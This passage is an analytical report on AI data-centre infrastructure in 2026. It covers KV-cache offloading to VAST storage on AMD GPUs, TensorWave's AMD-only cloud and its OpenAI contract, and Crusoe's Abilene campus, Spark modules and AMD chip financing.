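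Storing the cache at one byte per number halves it to about 21 terabytes, which would fit in the rack with some space left for the model, and the studies Singh reviewed found no loss of quality from doing so. Rana, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*, use half a byte per number on AMD's MI355X and move the less active parts of the cache to CPU memory. Newer models also need less cache. GLM-5.3 uses 48.4 kilobytes per token (Ibrahim, 2026, *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU*), so a thousand conversations would take about 6 terabytes.

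Longer contexts, however, need a larger cache. At a million tokens, a single Llama conversation would need 328 gigabytes. Frick and Bates, who work for AMD, warn that one request of that length can create over 600 gigabytes of cache, "more than the HBM capacity of an entire MI455X node". That is more than one MI455X can hold, but a Helios tray has four, with 1.7 terabytes of HBM in total.

### When reloading beats recomputing

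Ibrahim, of the software company Multiverse Computing, gives a simple way to compare the two options:

- Time to recompute = tokens ÷ prefill speed
- Time to reload = fixed delay + (tokens × bytes per token) ÷ storage bandwidth

If the fixed delay is small enough to ignore, the number of tokens cancels out. Reloading is then faster whenever the storage bandwidth exceeds the bytes per token multiplied by the prefill speed.

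Singh works through an example using the Llama model with 128,000 tokens. Prefill takes about 39 million billion operations, or 25 seconds on one B200 running at 70% of its peak. That is 5,120 tokens per second, so the break-even bandwidth is 1.7 gigabytes per second. A 400-gigabit network link carries 50 gigabytes per second and would deliver the whole cache in 0.84 seconds, about 30 times faster than the GPU could rebuild it. Even if eight GPUs shared the prefill perfectly and finished in three seconds, the break-even bandwidth would rise only to about 13 gigabytes per second.

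Singh calculated these figures by assuming that the link runs at full speed. Ibrahim measured a production system in which the link ran far below full speed. The system ran GLM-5.3 on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs and kept saved caches in Valkey, an in-memory database. Recomputing a prompt of about 16,000 tokens took 0.31 seconds, while reloading its cache took 0.88 seconds. The break-even bandwidth was 2.5 gigabytes per second, close to Singh's, but Valkey delivered at most 1.7.

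The problem got worse under heavy traffic. Each reload blocked all eight GPUs, and requests arrived faster than the system could load their caches, so the queue kept growing while the GPUs were busy only 7% of the time. Ibrahim raised the bandwidth to 10.8 gigabytes per second by splitting the cache among eight Valkey servers, and also fixed several software faults. After these changes, 99% of requests finished their prefill within 0.67 seconds, down from 83 seconds.

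Even after these repairs, each reload had a fixed delay of about a third of a second. For prompts shorter than about 17,000 tokens, recomputing on the GPUs would therefore be faster than reloading, no matter how fast the storage was. Reloading could still be worthwhile on a busy system because it leaves the GPUs free for other requests.

Other researchers found the same dependence on length and bandwidth. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) tested a small Llama model with solid-state drives. For an 8,000-token prompt, loading from the drives was faster than recomputing only if they already held at least 78% of the prompt. For an 80,000-token prompt, 8% was enough. In an example from *VeriCache* (2026), Amazon's S3 storage service takes five seconds to load a 100,000-token cache for a 32-billion-parameter model at about 3 gigabytes per second, and recomputing the cache could take no longer. A company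 that wants to reload caches therefore needs faster storage than the cheap kind it uses for archives.

The faster option isn't always cheaper. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) compares the cost of storing and moving a cache with the cost of recomputing it. Which is cheaper depends heavily on how often someone reuses the cache. Storing the cache for instructions that precede every customer's conversation will quickly save more than it costs, but storing one for a conversation that nobody resumes wastes money.

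For the thousand Llama conversations, the network could become the next limit. If each user sent one message a minute and the system reloaded the cache each time, storage would have to deliver about 716 gigabytes per second. At VAST's 9.7 terabytes per second, a large installation could probably manage this. But the 18 front-end network cards in a Helios rack carry at most 900 gigabytes per second in total, so reloading would use about four-fifths of their capacity. An operator would do better to keep the most active conversations in HBM or CPU memory and send only the rest to storage.

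### From VAST's drives to AMD's GPUs

AMD's Pollara 400 network card connects Instinct GPUs to VAST storage, according to VAST's July announcement in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026*. The GPU server reads files through NFS, a long-established protocol for sharing files over a network. It can use NFS with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card moves data in and out of memory without the CPU copying it.

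AMD's own software for this purpose is Infinity Context, which it introduced on 22 July. Frick and Bates explain what happens when a request arrives:

1. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, receives the prompt.
2. LMCache, which keeps track of saved caches, checks whether the GPU or the CPU memory already holds the beginning of the text. If neither does, it looks in network storage.
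3. NIXL, a transfer program that Nvidia created and AMD helps maintain, starts the transfer through the network card.
4. AMD's hipFile library moves the data from the storage directly into HBM, bypassing CPU memory.
5. LMCache signals that the cache is ready, and the GPU processes only the new text.

The match normally has to start from the first token, because each part of the cache depends on all the text before it. An application that puts the date and time at the top of every prompt can make the saved cache useless.

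Infinity Context supported the MI300X and MI350 series at launch, and AMD listed Helios as "upcoming". AMD planned a preview for September 2026 and a full launch by the end of the year. It names Dell, HPE and NetApp alongside VAST as makers of compatible storage, so customers can choose another supplier. However, with software from so many organisations involved, it may be unclear who should fix a slow system.

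VAST, AMD and the networking company DriveNets have a reference architecture that combines Helios with VAST's software and DriveNets' network. It includes guidance for cloud companies on how much storage and networking to buy for different kinds of work. StorageReview's *VAST Data and AMD Claim 9x Faster Time-to-First-Token With KV Cache Offload* described the architecture as still in development. DriveNets' chief executive said its throughput and time to first token are better than publicly available results, but gave no numbers.

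VAST can also delete saved caches automatically after a set time. A cache is derived from the user's text and may reveal its contents, so a hospital or bank would need rules for deleting caches, much as it does for the original documents.

### VAST's test on an MI355X

VAST's main performance claim on AMD hardware comes from a test in its own laboratory, described in *Beyond HBM Limits* (Heilper and Nieh, 2026). The test ran gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on one MI355X, with contexts of 120,000 to 128,000 tokens and 1 to 300 simultaneous requests. An 800-gigabit network connected the server to VAST storage, and LMCache managed the caches. With saved caches, the first token arrived nine times sooner and the system produced 9.7 times as many tokens per second.

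Both figures compare VAST's storage with recomputing the context at the start of every turn, which is about the worst way to run long conversations. A normal server keeps recent caches in HBM for as long as they fit, and can move others to its own CPU memory. Heilper and Nieh's team also tested CPU memory, but the headline figures don't include that comparison, which is the one a buyer most needs.

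A summary of the same article on the VAST Data community forum gives much lower figures, 5.8 times for the first token and 6.2 times for throughput, and may reflect an earlier version of the test. Either result would be a large improvement, but buyers have reason to ask VAST which one to expect and why they differ. According to a note in the article, AMD reviewed the claims but did not independently verify them. VAST Data's *VAST AI Operating System with AMD*, however, calls the two companies' systems "jointly validated". Both statements can be true if the companies tested whether the products work together, not how fast they are.

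There are good reasons to expect a smaller gain on Helios. Heilper and Nieh point out that a slower GPU would benefit more from saved caches because it takes longer to recompute them. By the same reasoning, the much faster MI455X should benefit less. The test also gave a single GPU an 800-gigabit network, while four GPUs in a Helios tray share one 400-gigabit front-end card, so each gets an eighth as much bandwidth. AMD plans to let Infinity Context also use the faster network between racks, which could more than make up the difference. In December 2026, VAST's AMD page still advertised the MI355X results and had none for Helios.

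### The EBox and CNode-X

Supermicro sells a simpler form of VAST's system called the EBox, which dates from 2024 and combines the functions of a CNode and a DBox in one ordinary server. The server is a one-rack-unit Supermicro H14 with a single AMD EPYC CPU and up to 12 drives. An ordinary server is more likely to fail than a DBox, which has a spare for every important part, so VAST designed EBox systems to keep working when two servers are down.

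The EBox is the best-established part of VAST's work with AMD. Supermicro reports that large storage customers have widely adopted it, though it gives no numbers. The EBox's AMD part is a CPU, however, and the storage works the same way whichever GPUs it feeds. Its network cards come from Nvidia. VAST has chosen Venice for the next EBox and its next separate CNode servers, mainly because the chip supports PCIe 6, which is twice as fast as PCIe 5.

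The newer CNode-X adds GPUs to the storage system to speed up tasks such as turning documents into vectors and searching them. Supermicro and VAST launched it on 25 February 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Supermicro, VAST Data Bundle AI Infrastructure to Expedite Factory Deployments*. It follows an Nvidia reference design and combines EPYC-based EBoxes, Nvidia switches, and servers that each have an Intel CPU and two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Customers can connect VAST storage to a cluster of AMD GPUs, but the GPU-accelerated version uses Nvidia GPUs.

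### LMCache and other places to keep a cache

Tensormesh, a company run by one of LMCache's creators, offers another way to get more out of AMD's GPU memory. The investment arms of AMD and Nvidia both took part in a $20 million funding round that Tensormesh announced in 2026. Tensormesh's *LMCache enables AMD GPUs to overflow KV cache onto a multi-tier memory*, published in July, reports a test on a Dell server with eight MI355 GPUs. With a 300-gigabyte set of documents and the Kimi K2.6 model, reusing caches from CPU memory and Dell storage cut the time to first token from 3.4 seconds to less than half a second. As the load grew, output held steady at about 48 tokens per second with the software but fell by almost 40% without it.

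Tensormesh competes with VAST less than this suggests, since VAST's own test relied on LMCache. LMCache keeps track of the caches and can store them on VAST or on other systems, such as Ceph, which is free. It also works without separate storage. On the MI300X, LMCache (2026) claims improvements of 3 to 10 times from combining GPU memory, CPU memory and local disks.

VAST's direct competitors are other storage companies. Dell advertises a first token up to 19 times faster than with standard vLLM, and claims to have beaten VAST in its own tests. Dell's figure of 19 can't be compared with VAST's figure of 9 unless both tests used the same model, GPU and length of text. Almost any system can show a large speedup if the prompt is long enough and the baseline recomputes all of it each time.

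*CALVO* (2026) reports that some operators pool the unused memory of many servers into one large cache because solid-state drives and cloud storage are often too slow. AMD has worked with the Chinese AI company Moonshot on a similar system for the MI355X, which combines a shared pool of memory with a scheduler for agents' requests. Memory costs more than flash and loses its contents when the power fails, but the GPUs can recompute a lost cache.

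## TensorWave and a cloud built only on AMD GPUs

Supermicro and VAST Data sell to organisations that run their own GPUs. Companies that would rather rent them can use a neocloud such as TensorWave, which is based in Las Vegas and offers only AMD GPUs. It started in 2023 and is still small. *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) lists 35 megawatts of installed capacity and 225 staff in November 2026. That month, TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts, 13 times its installed capacity.

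### Why TensorWave chose AMD

TensorWave's founders bet that customers short of computing power would care more about availability and performance than about the chip's brand. Darrick Horton, a co-founder and the chief executive, said in SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud strategy drives TensorWave's approach* (2026) that they had looked for a company able to build and ship a rival to Nvidia's products at scale, and that AMD was "really the only credible challenger". He was speaking at AMD's conference, in coverage that AMD sponsored, so he was unlikely to say otherwise, but he had already built a company on that opinion. TensorWave was the first public cloud to install AMD's MI300X, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026), and it later added the MI325X and the MI355X.

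Horton said TensorWave stays with one supplier so that it can focus. He argued that large clusters are hard to run reliably and that customers suffer if their provider isn't the best at it. TensorWave's engineers have to learn only one family of chips, with its drivers and typical faults, while a cloud with several suppliers has to divide that effort.

Reliability matters so much in this business because a large training job uses thousands of GPUs at once, and one failure can stop the whole job. If each GPU ran for five years on average before a fault, a cluster of 8,192 would have a fault about every five hours, and a cluster of 135,000 about every 20 minutes. A good operator finds the faulty machine quickly, swaps in a spare and restarts the job from its last checkpoint.

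Horton's claim is plausible, but SiliconANGLE's account of the interview has no figures for uptime or interrupted jobs. A customer could test the claim by asking how many of the hours it pays for in a long training job would go into work that isn't lost.

### What customers rent

In July 2025 TensorWave announced a liquid-cooled cluster of 8,192 MI325X GPUs. It called this the largest AMD training cluster in North America, according to *TensorWave just deployed the largest AMD GPU training cluster in North America*. AMD rates the MI325X at 1,000 watts, so the GPUs alone would take about 8 of TensorWave's 35 megawatts.

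Each MI325X has 256 gigabytes of HBM. The total is about 2.1 petabytes, as much as in 67 Helios racks. But the GPUs are tightly connected only in groups of eight, and each group has about 2 terabytes, compared with 31 terabytes in a Helios rack. That difference is the main technical reason a TensorWave customer would want Helios.

The MI355X is the newest GPU in the fleet, with slightly more memory than the MI325X. TensorWave advertises that downloading a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to this GPU takes about 75% less time. That helps a customer who starts extra copies of a model when demand jumps, because a GPU can't run the model until the weights arrive. The same page, TensorWave's *AMD-EXCLUSIVE CLOUD PLATFORM*, lists two common security certifications, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, and compliance with HIPAA, the US health data law. A hospital or bank would ask for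 these first, though they concern data protection, not cluster performance.

TensorWave also offers engineers who work alongside customers from the first day. That help is probably more useful on AMD hardware than on Nvidia's, since fewer companies have staff who already know ROCm. TensorWave's customers include Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other businesses, and Luma AI, which makes video-generating models, according to PCWPlus' *Az AMD 350 milliós AI-megrendeléssel üzenne az Nvidiának*. Both have engineers who can tune software for an unfamiliar chip, so a retailer or an insurer might find switching to AMD harder than they did.

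Ilya Tabakh, TensorWave's vice president of innovation, told SiliconANGLE that customers ultimately care whether a watt or a dollar brings them the result they expected, not about tokens. Suppose one cloud charges $2 an hour for a GPU that processes 100 insurance claims in that time, and another charges $3 for one that processes 180. The second is cheaper, at 1.7 cents per claim instead of 2, but if it gets more claims wrong, the first may be the better buy. By this test, most published comparisons between AMD and Nvidia are of little use to a customer, because they cover only operations or tokens per second.

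Tabakh also argued that hyperscalers are good generalists, but that AI needs more GPUs packed more closely together, in buildings that resemble industrial plants. A company with an older fleet and a wide mix of staff has many machines and people that don't help with this. He has a point, since few existing server rooms could take a 245-kilowatt rack. But Microsoft and Oracle have chosen Helios too, and they can afford to put up new buildings and hire specialists. TensorWave's advantage over them may be that it moves faster and gives AMD customers more attention, which a hyperscaler can match if it decides those customers are worth the effort.

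### ScalarLM

ScalarLM, TensorWave's open-source platform, combines language model training and inference in one system. A company that adapts a model to its own work often needs two systems, one to train the model and another to answer users' requests with it. Each has its own software and may have its own GPUs, and the company has to copy the trained model from one to the other.

An insurer, for instance, might want a model that drafts replies to customers. It would start with an open model and a few thousand old letters, each paired with a good reply. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until its drafts resemble those replies. Staff can then send letters to the new version. If the drafts about flood damage are poor, the insurer adds more flood letters to the examples and trains again. With training and inference in one system, it can repeat this cycle without moving the model between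 sets of software.

Tabakh presented ScalarLM mainly as a way to start sooner. A company can find out whether a model suits its task before it discusses building a data centre and connecting it to the corporate network. It can also measure how much computing the task needs, which is useful even if the company then decides to rent elsewhere.

AI software that runs unchanged on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, such as ScalarLM, usually relies on a framework like PyTorch for the chip-specific work. To multiply two tables of numbers, for example, the program calls PyTorch, which uses Nvidia's CUDA libraries or AMD's ROCm, depending on the GPU. Programs with parts written directly for CUDA need more work before they can run on ROCm. Even a portable program may run faster on one chip than on the other, and tiny differences in rounding can change a model's output. A company that switches should therefore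 repeat its tests, even if it doesn't have to rewrite any code.

This portability also makes it easier for customers to leave. A company that has built its work around ScalarLM can take the same code to a cloud with Nvidia GPUs when its contract ends. TensorWave promises AI "without vendor lock-in" on its website, and that is true for customers in this sense, although TensorWave itself is tied to AMD as its only chip vendor.

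TensorWave probably gains more from portability than it loses. Nvidia has most of the market, so far more potential customers use CUDA than ROCm. A tool that lets code run on both removes one of their reasons not to try AMD. Once they become customers, TensorWave has to keep them with its prices, its engineers and its ability to supply GPUs when others can't.

### Funding and sites

TensorWave announced a $350 million Series B funding round on 10 June 2026. AMD's investment arm and the asset manager Magnetar co-led the round, which valued the company at $1.55 billion. *TensorWave raises $350M as AMD funds its Nvidia rival* (Dina, 2026) reports that this was nearly four times its value a year earlier, which implies about $400 million in mid-2025. Telecompaper's *TensorWave banks USD 350 million in series B round* lists Maverick Silicon, Nexus Venture Partners and Western Frontier as returning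 investors. TensorWave raised its $100 million Series A in 2025, though the company's own timeline dates it to 2026, apparently by mistake.

Investors put $350 million into TensorWave's Series B, and only part of it was meant for MI355X capacity, as PCWPlus reported. Some coverage treated the round as an order for AMD, including the headline of Mujtaba's *AMD's Instinct MI355X Snags a $350 Million Customer*. AMD itself supplied some of the money. A GPU sale to a company AMD has funded is real, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer AMD hasn't funded.

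TensorWave claims to have secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data centre capacity, but the parts of its growth with known figures are much smaller.

| Capacity | Megawatts | Place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 35 | Several clusters | Running |
| TecFusions agreement, January 2026 | 20 | Pennsylvania and Arizona | Signed; may overlap with the installed total |
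| Fermi lease, August 2026 | 222 | Carson County, Texas | Abandoned in November |
| OpenAI contract, November 2026 | 457 | Several US sites, not named | First capacity due in the first half of 2027 |

TensorWave signed a lease with Fermi that came to nothing. Fermi is developing Project Matador, a Texas campus with its own power supply. *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026), from Foley & Lardner, the law firm that represented TensorWave, describes a binding 15-year lease, worth about $6.5 billion, for a finished 222-megawatt facility. The facility would have housed tens of thousands of AMD GPUs. Fermi (2026) expected to start delivering it in the second half of 2027 and hoped to expand to more than 650 megawatts.

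The rent would have averaged about $430 million a year, more than TensorWave had just raised in its largest funding round. A landlord building for such a tenant wants a third party to guarantee the rent. According to Fermi, the two companies moved the closing date in September to the end of October while they continued to negotiate a guaranty. AMD then agreed to provide credit support for the first phase, and Fermi's shares rose about 14% (Holloway, 2026, *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal*).

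Fermi and TensorWave still parted ways in early November. A month later, the only document Fermi had with any tenant was a non-binding letter of intent, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### The OpenAI contract and Helios

TensorWave announced its adoption of Helios on 23 July 2026, during AMD's conference. Converge Digest's *TensorWave Expands AI Cloud with AMD Helios Rackscale* reported that the company was expanding its cloud "by deploying" the racks. Burke more cautiously listed TensorWave among companies that were deploying Helios or had pledged to. In a statement to AMD, co-founder Jeff Tatarchuk promised customers better economics at scale but gave no quantities or dates.

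Under its 16 November contract with OpenAI, TensorWave will provide 457 megawatts of capacity for six years. It will use MI455X GPUs at sites designed for Helios, with Ethernet connecting the racks. OpenAI will be the only tenant. Dina reports that the first capacity should start in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

The companies haven't disclosed the number of GPUs, but the power capacity sets a rough upper limit. The 457 megawatts cover the computing equipment and exclude cooling and electrical losses, so the sites will need a larger grid connection. At 245 kilowatts per rack, 457 megawatts could power about 1,900 Helios racks, or 135,000 GPUs. The real number will be lower because storage, network switches and other servers also need power. TensorWave's current 35 megawatts could power about 140 such racks.

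TensorWave will need far more money for this than the $350 million it raised in its Series B in June. CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, took out a loan in August that covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs it is buying, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and it has to fund the rest itself. On those terms, TensorWave's whole $350 million would support about $1.2 billion of GPUs, or less than $9,000 for each of the 135,000. The memory alone in one MI455X would cost more than $21,000 at the $50 per gigabyte that two AMD engineers gave for the previous generation of HBM. TensorWave therefore has to raise several times as much as it did in June, or get OpenAI, AMD or a lender to carry more of the cost.

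The contract should help TensorWave borrow. CoreWeave pays about 7% on a loan secured on its contract with Meta, and between 9% and 15% on the loans it guarantees itself. TensorWave could borrow against OpenAI's promise to pay in a similar way, though lenders may trust OpenAI less than they trust Meta. The six-year term is also longer than the roughly four and a half years CoreWeave has to repay its newer loans.

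Building leases are harder to match to the contract. The Fermi lease was to run for 15 years. If TensorWave signs similar leases for the OpenAI sites, it will still owe nine years of rent when OpenAI's commitment ends. At Fermi's price, the rent on 457 megawatts would be about $890 million a year, or about $8 billion over those nine years. By then the MI455X will be old, and TensorWave will have to persuade OpenAI to renew or find other tenants for new equipment.

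OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement with AMD to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. In return, OpenAI can earn the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, which gives it an unusual reason to want the hardware delivered. Nexithon Technologies explains that the first part of this right becomes available after delivery of the first gigawatt, and the last only after all six gigawatts are delivered and AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

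Piotr Tomasik, TensorWave's president, puts the company's contract at about 8% of the 6-gigawatt programme. Nexithon Technologies is less sure, because TensorWave's announcement leaves unclear whether its megawatts count towards the six gigawatts or are additional to them. If they do count, any delay at TensorWave would also delay OpenAI's shares.

TensorWave's timetable is tight. It expects to have more than 1,000 employees by the end of 2027, over four times as many as now, to run about 13 times as much equipment. It lost 222 megawatts of planned space no more than two weeks before it announced the contract, and it hasn't named the sites that will take the racks. As of early December 2026, it had not reported any Helios racks in operation. TensorWave already advertises the system on its *AMD Instinct MI455X* page, but the earliest date given for any of its racks is the first half of 2027.

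### The case for one supplier, and against it

Specialising in AMD GPUs has clearly helped TensorWave so far. If it had chosen Nvidia, it would have been another small buyer waiting behind companies with far more money. With AMD, it got the MI300X before any other public cloud, then an investment, then an offer of credit support for its landlord's building. AMD needs clouds that show its GPUs working at scale, and TensorWave has no Nvidia GPUs to which it could assign its best engineers instead.

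Using only AMD GPUs also simplifies TensorWave's operations. The same spare parts fit more of the fleet, and a fix for one customer's ROCm problem often works for the next. It is unclear how far these advantages will extend to Helios, because its liquid-cooled cabinets of 72 GPUs have little in common mechanically with eight-GPU servers. Like every other buyer, TensorWave will have to learn much of how to run them from scratch.

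TensorWave's early access to AMD's GPUs is less certain than it used to be. In 2023 few companies wanted them for large AI models, so a start-up could get them first. For Helios, TensorWave is listed alongside OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which can order far more. OpenAI expected its racks from the fourth quarter of 2026, before any TensorWave capacity that has an announced date. AMD may favor a company it partly owns, but it seems unlikely to make a customer with a multi-gigawatt commitment wait.

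TensorWave also has no protection if AMD is late. A cloud that buys from both AMD and Nvidia could fill some of its space with Nvidia racks, although a hall designed for double-width Helios cabinets would need changes first. A serious fault in ROCm could affect every TensorWave customer at once, and a disappointing generation of AMD chips would leave the company with nothing better to offer for a year or more. In the Supermicro series, Umair Piracha of Crusoe made the opposite argument to Horton's, saying he aims to standardise on outcomes and stay free to choose the technology.

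TensorWave also has fewer potential customers, because companies whose programs depend on CUDA must adapt them first. This matters less for now because OpenAI has the engineers to adapt its own software and will take everything TensorWave builds under their contract. But if TensorWave adds no other capacity by early 2028, about 93% of its capacity will go to OpenAI, making it almost as dependent on one buyer as it is on AMD, its only GPU supplier.

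Smaller customers can't rent any of those racks. To use Helios at TensorWave, they will have to wait for capacity beyond the 457 megawatts, and the company has given no date for that. Until then, they can rent the MI355X in groups of eight.

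## Crusoe and the power and buildings behind an AI cloud

Crusoe, based in Denver, began in 2018 by placing computers near oil and gas sites to use surplus energy, and its first customers mined cryptocurrency, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026). It now builds some of the largest AI data centres in the United States and rents out GPUs through Crusoe Cloud.

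Chase Lochmiller, a co-founder and the chief executive of Crusoe, speaks of controlling the infrastructure "from electrons to tokens" (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*). A company that secures the power, puts up the building and runs the cloud can plan all three together, and it keeps the profit a landlord would take. Crusoe can do all three, but at its best-documented sites it has shared the work with other companies.

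### Abilene, from power line to GPU

Crusoe's flagship campus is in Abilene, Texas. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land, secures the grid connection and manages the energy supply, while Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data centre. Crusoe (2026) described this division of labour in July, when the two companies announced a second site with the same arrangement. Oracle rents the Abilene buildings, supplies the computers and rents out the computing capacity to OpenAI, without any involvement from Crusoe Cloud. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025, according to the research firm Sacra.

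Crusoe's main contribution is speed. Crusoe (2026) argued in June that developers usually arrange the power before they start building, whereas it plans the two together. It also makes electrical components with long delivery times at its own factories in Colorado, Oklahoma and Louisiana, and ships them ready to install. This matters because buyers can wait a year or more for switchgear, the equipment that distributes power and cuts it off in a fault, and a finished building is useless without it.

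A Crusoe interviewee said in March 2026, in a video on Dailymotion, that each of the first two buildings has about 103 megawatts for computers and a total power capacity of a little over 140 megawatts. The difference covers cooling, electrical losses and reserve. At 245 kilowatts per rack, one building could power about 420 Helios racks, though these two house Nvidia racks.

Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 and had power in the first two buildings within a year. It started six more in early 2025. The law firm Husch Blackwell, which worked on the financing, expected them to have power by mid-2026, but by March 2026 Crusoe was aiming to finish at the end of the year. In June two buildings were in operation and six were still under construction. If Crusoe meets its year-end target, it will have built the six in about 21 months, a faster rate than the first two in 12.

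The eight buildings will have a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. They belong to a $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, so the shell, power and cooling cost about $12.5 million per megawatt, excluding GPUs. Sacra puts the financing at $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, backed by a 15-year lease.

Next door, Crusoe is building a two-building campus for Microsoft, with 336 megawatts for computers in each building. Crusoe (2026) expected to connect the first building to power in mid-2027. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and public filings, estimates that the building will begin operating in September 2027. Both dates may be right, because installing and testing the computers takes time after the power comes on. Epoch AI recorded no computing power at the site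 in July 2026, and it expects Microsoft to install Nvidia's Rubin chips there.

### Gas turbines, bills and water

The Microsoft campus will have its own 900-megawatt power plant, which TechSpot reports will burn gas. The industry calls such a plant "behind the meter" because its electricity reaches the data centre without passing through the public grid. According to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe CEO Chase Lochmiller on AI infrastructure bottlenecks* (2026), Lochmiller wants to build power on site because electricity, rather than chips, limits AI construction, along with a shortage of electricians and other skilled workers. A data centre with its own plant can open before the grid has enough capacity to supply it.

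*Crusoe AI puts energy first to power sustainable AI infrastructure at scale* (Godwin, 2026) describes a surge of antipathy towards data centres in local communities. Residents commonly object to higher electricity bills, pollution and water use, and Crusoe has an answer to each.

Crusoe has made what it calls a ratepayer protection pledge. Under it, Crusoe data centres with their own generators would export surplus electricity to the local grid, which Lochmiller argues would lower prices for other customers. This could work in Abilene while the campus is filling up. Once both buildings are full, their computers alone will use 672 of the plant's 900 megawatts. Cooling and losses will take more, and some generators will need to be kept in reserve for repairs, so there may be little left to export.

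Concerns about pollution are harder to answer. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so one running at 900 megawatts all year would emit about three million tonnes. Crusoe points to its wider mix of energy sources, including wind in Abilene and geothermal and hydroelectric power in Iceland. Crusoe's *Our Newsroom* lists a March 2026 agreement for 12 gigawatt-hours of iron-air batteries from Form Energy, but also a June agreement with Bergen Engines for about 750 megawatts of generating capacity. The company's stated mission in June 2025 was to align computing "with the future of the climate", but a year later it was to "accelerate the abundance of energy and intelligence" and did not mention the climate.

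Crusoe's reply on water is more convincing. Its new Texas campuses have closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid instead of evaporating it. But such systems generally need more electricity than evaporative ones, particularly in a hot place like West Texas.

Crusoe also stresses the local benefits. It expects the first eight Abilene buildings to bring in up to 32% of the city's budgeted property tax revenue and up to 25% of the county's. The sites create few permanent jobs for their size. Crusoe and Lancium promise just over 100 at the planned one-gigawatt campus in Childress, Texas.

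### Spark, a data centre on a truck

A campus the size of Abilene suits training, in which thousands of GPUs work on one model. Inference can run at much smaller sites, and Lochmiller told the *Wall Street Journal* that using an Abilene for it "can be a bit of overkill". In September 2026 Crusoe promoted an alternative called Spark, a modular data centre that it builds in a factory and trucks to wherever there is spare power. Crusoe claims this cuts on-site construction from years to weeks.

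Erwan Menard, a senior vice president of engineering at Crusoe, told theCUBE that one Spark unit delivers half a megawatt of computing. That would power at most two Helios racks, with almost nothing left for storage or other servers. Crusoe's plant outside Denver should eventually produce up to a gigawatt of Spark capacity a year, or about 2,000 units.

Crusoe already runs Spark units in Reno, Nevada, in partnership with Redwood Materials, a battery recycler. The units run on solar panels and used electric-car batteries. Reno is probably where Crusoe best fits its own description of itself, because it both makes and operates the modules, though Redwood supplies the batteries. According to Godwin, the partnership powers several thousand Nvidia Blackwell GPUs.

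Spark removes much of the building work, but it still needs a site, a permit, a fast data connection and half a megawatt of power. These are easier to find than a gigawatt. Spark units in different towns would not help a customer that wants thousands of GPUs working on a single job.

To fund this expansion, Crusoe announced the first closing of a $3.9 billion Series F round on 17 September 2026. The round valued the company at $30.9 billion including the new money, so the investors received about an eighth of the company. Atreides Management, Mubadala Capital and Valor Equity Partners led the round. Eleven months earlier, Crusoe (2025) had announced a $1.375 billion round at a valuation of just over $10 billion.

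The valuation depends heavily on work Crusoe hasn't finished. The company reports more than $140 billion in total contracted value, but it will earn much of that over many years, from buildings it still has to complete. Even $3.9 billion would pay for only about a quarter of the first Abilene campus, so Crusoe will still need partners and lenders.

### The AMD chips in Ohio

Lochmiller said in June 2025 that Crusoe planned to buy about 13,000 of AMD's MI355X GPUs for roughly $400 million, or about $31,000 each. According to *‘Neocloud’ Crusoe to buy $400 million worth of AMD chips* (Cherney, 2025), Crusoe would install them all in one liquid-cooled US facility, due to open that autumn, and rent them to one or more customers. On the same day, Crusoe (2025) announced that it would market and sell the service jointly with AMD.

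In February 2026, Babu, writing for Reuters, relayed a report in The Information about a $300 million loan from Goldman Sachs for Crusoe to buy and deploy AMD chips. The chips and related equipment serve as collateral. AMD agreed to rent the chips back if Crusoe couldn't find customers for them, and with that promise Crusoe got an interest rate of about 6%. The terms come from The Information's unnamed sources. Crusoe declined to comment, and AMD didn't immediately respond to Reuters. If the loan was for the purchase planned in 2025, it would cover three-quarters of the price.

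AMD's promise could save Crusoe $9 million to $27 million a year in interest. At 6%, the interest on $300 million is $18 million a year. At the 9% to 15% that CoreWeave pays on loans it guarantees itself, Crusoe would owe $27 million to $45 million a year.

The promise leaves AMD with some of the risk after the sale, because it could end up renting chips it had already counted as sold if demand for the MI355X is weak. Nvidia has made similar arrangements with its customers, and Babu notes that these have fed worries on Wall Street about circular deals. AMD has reportedly helped finance both neoclouds in the July series, Crusoe and TensorWave.

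The Ohio data centre does not fully fit Crusoe's account of doing everything itself. 5C, a Canadian developer backed by the investment firm Brookfield, was building it, and Crusoe was installing the chips. Crusoe's role there is to run the cloud, whereas in Abilene it supplies the building and another company runs the cloud.

By November 2026, Crusoe's *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU* page listed the MI355X as available to customers on Crusoe Cloud. The page doesn't give the number of GPUs, so it is unclear whether Crusoe has installed all 13,000.

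According to AMD's *Scalable AI Infrastructure with Renewable-Aligned Compute*, Crusoe's customers can pay as they go or reserve capacity. Crusoe was among the first clouds to offer virtual machines with the older MI300X. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but shares the physical server with others, so a small customer can rent part of an eight-GPU server instead of all of it. AMD advertises 99.98% uptime for Crusoe Cloud, or less than two hours of downtime a year, but says in a footnote that it hasn't tested or verified the claim.

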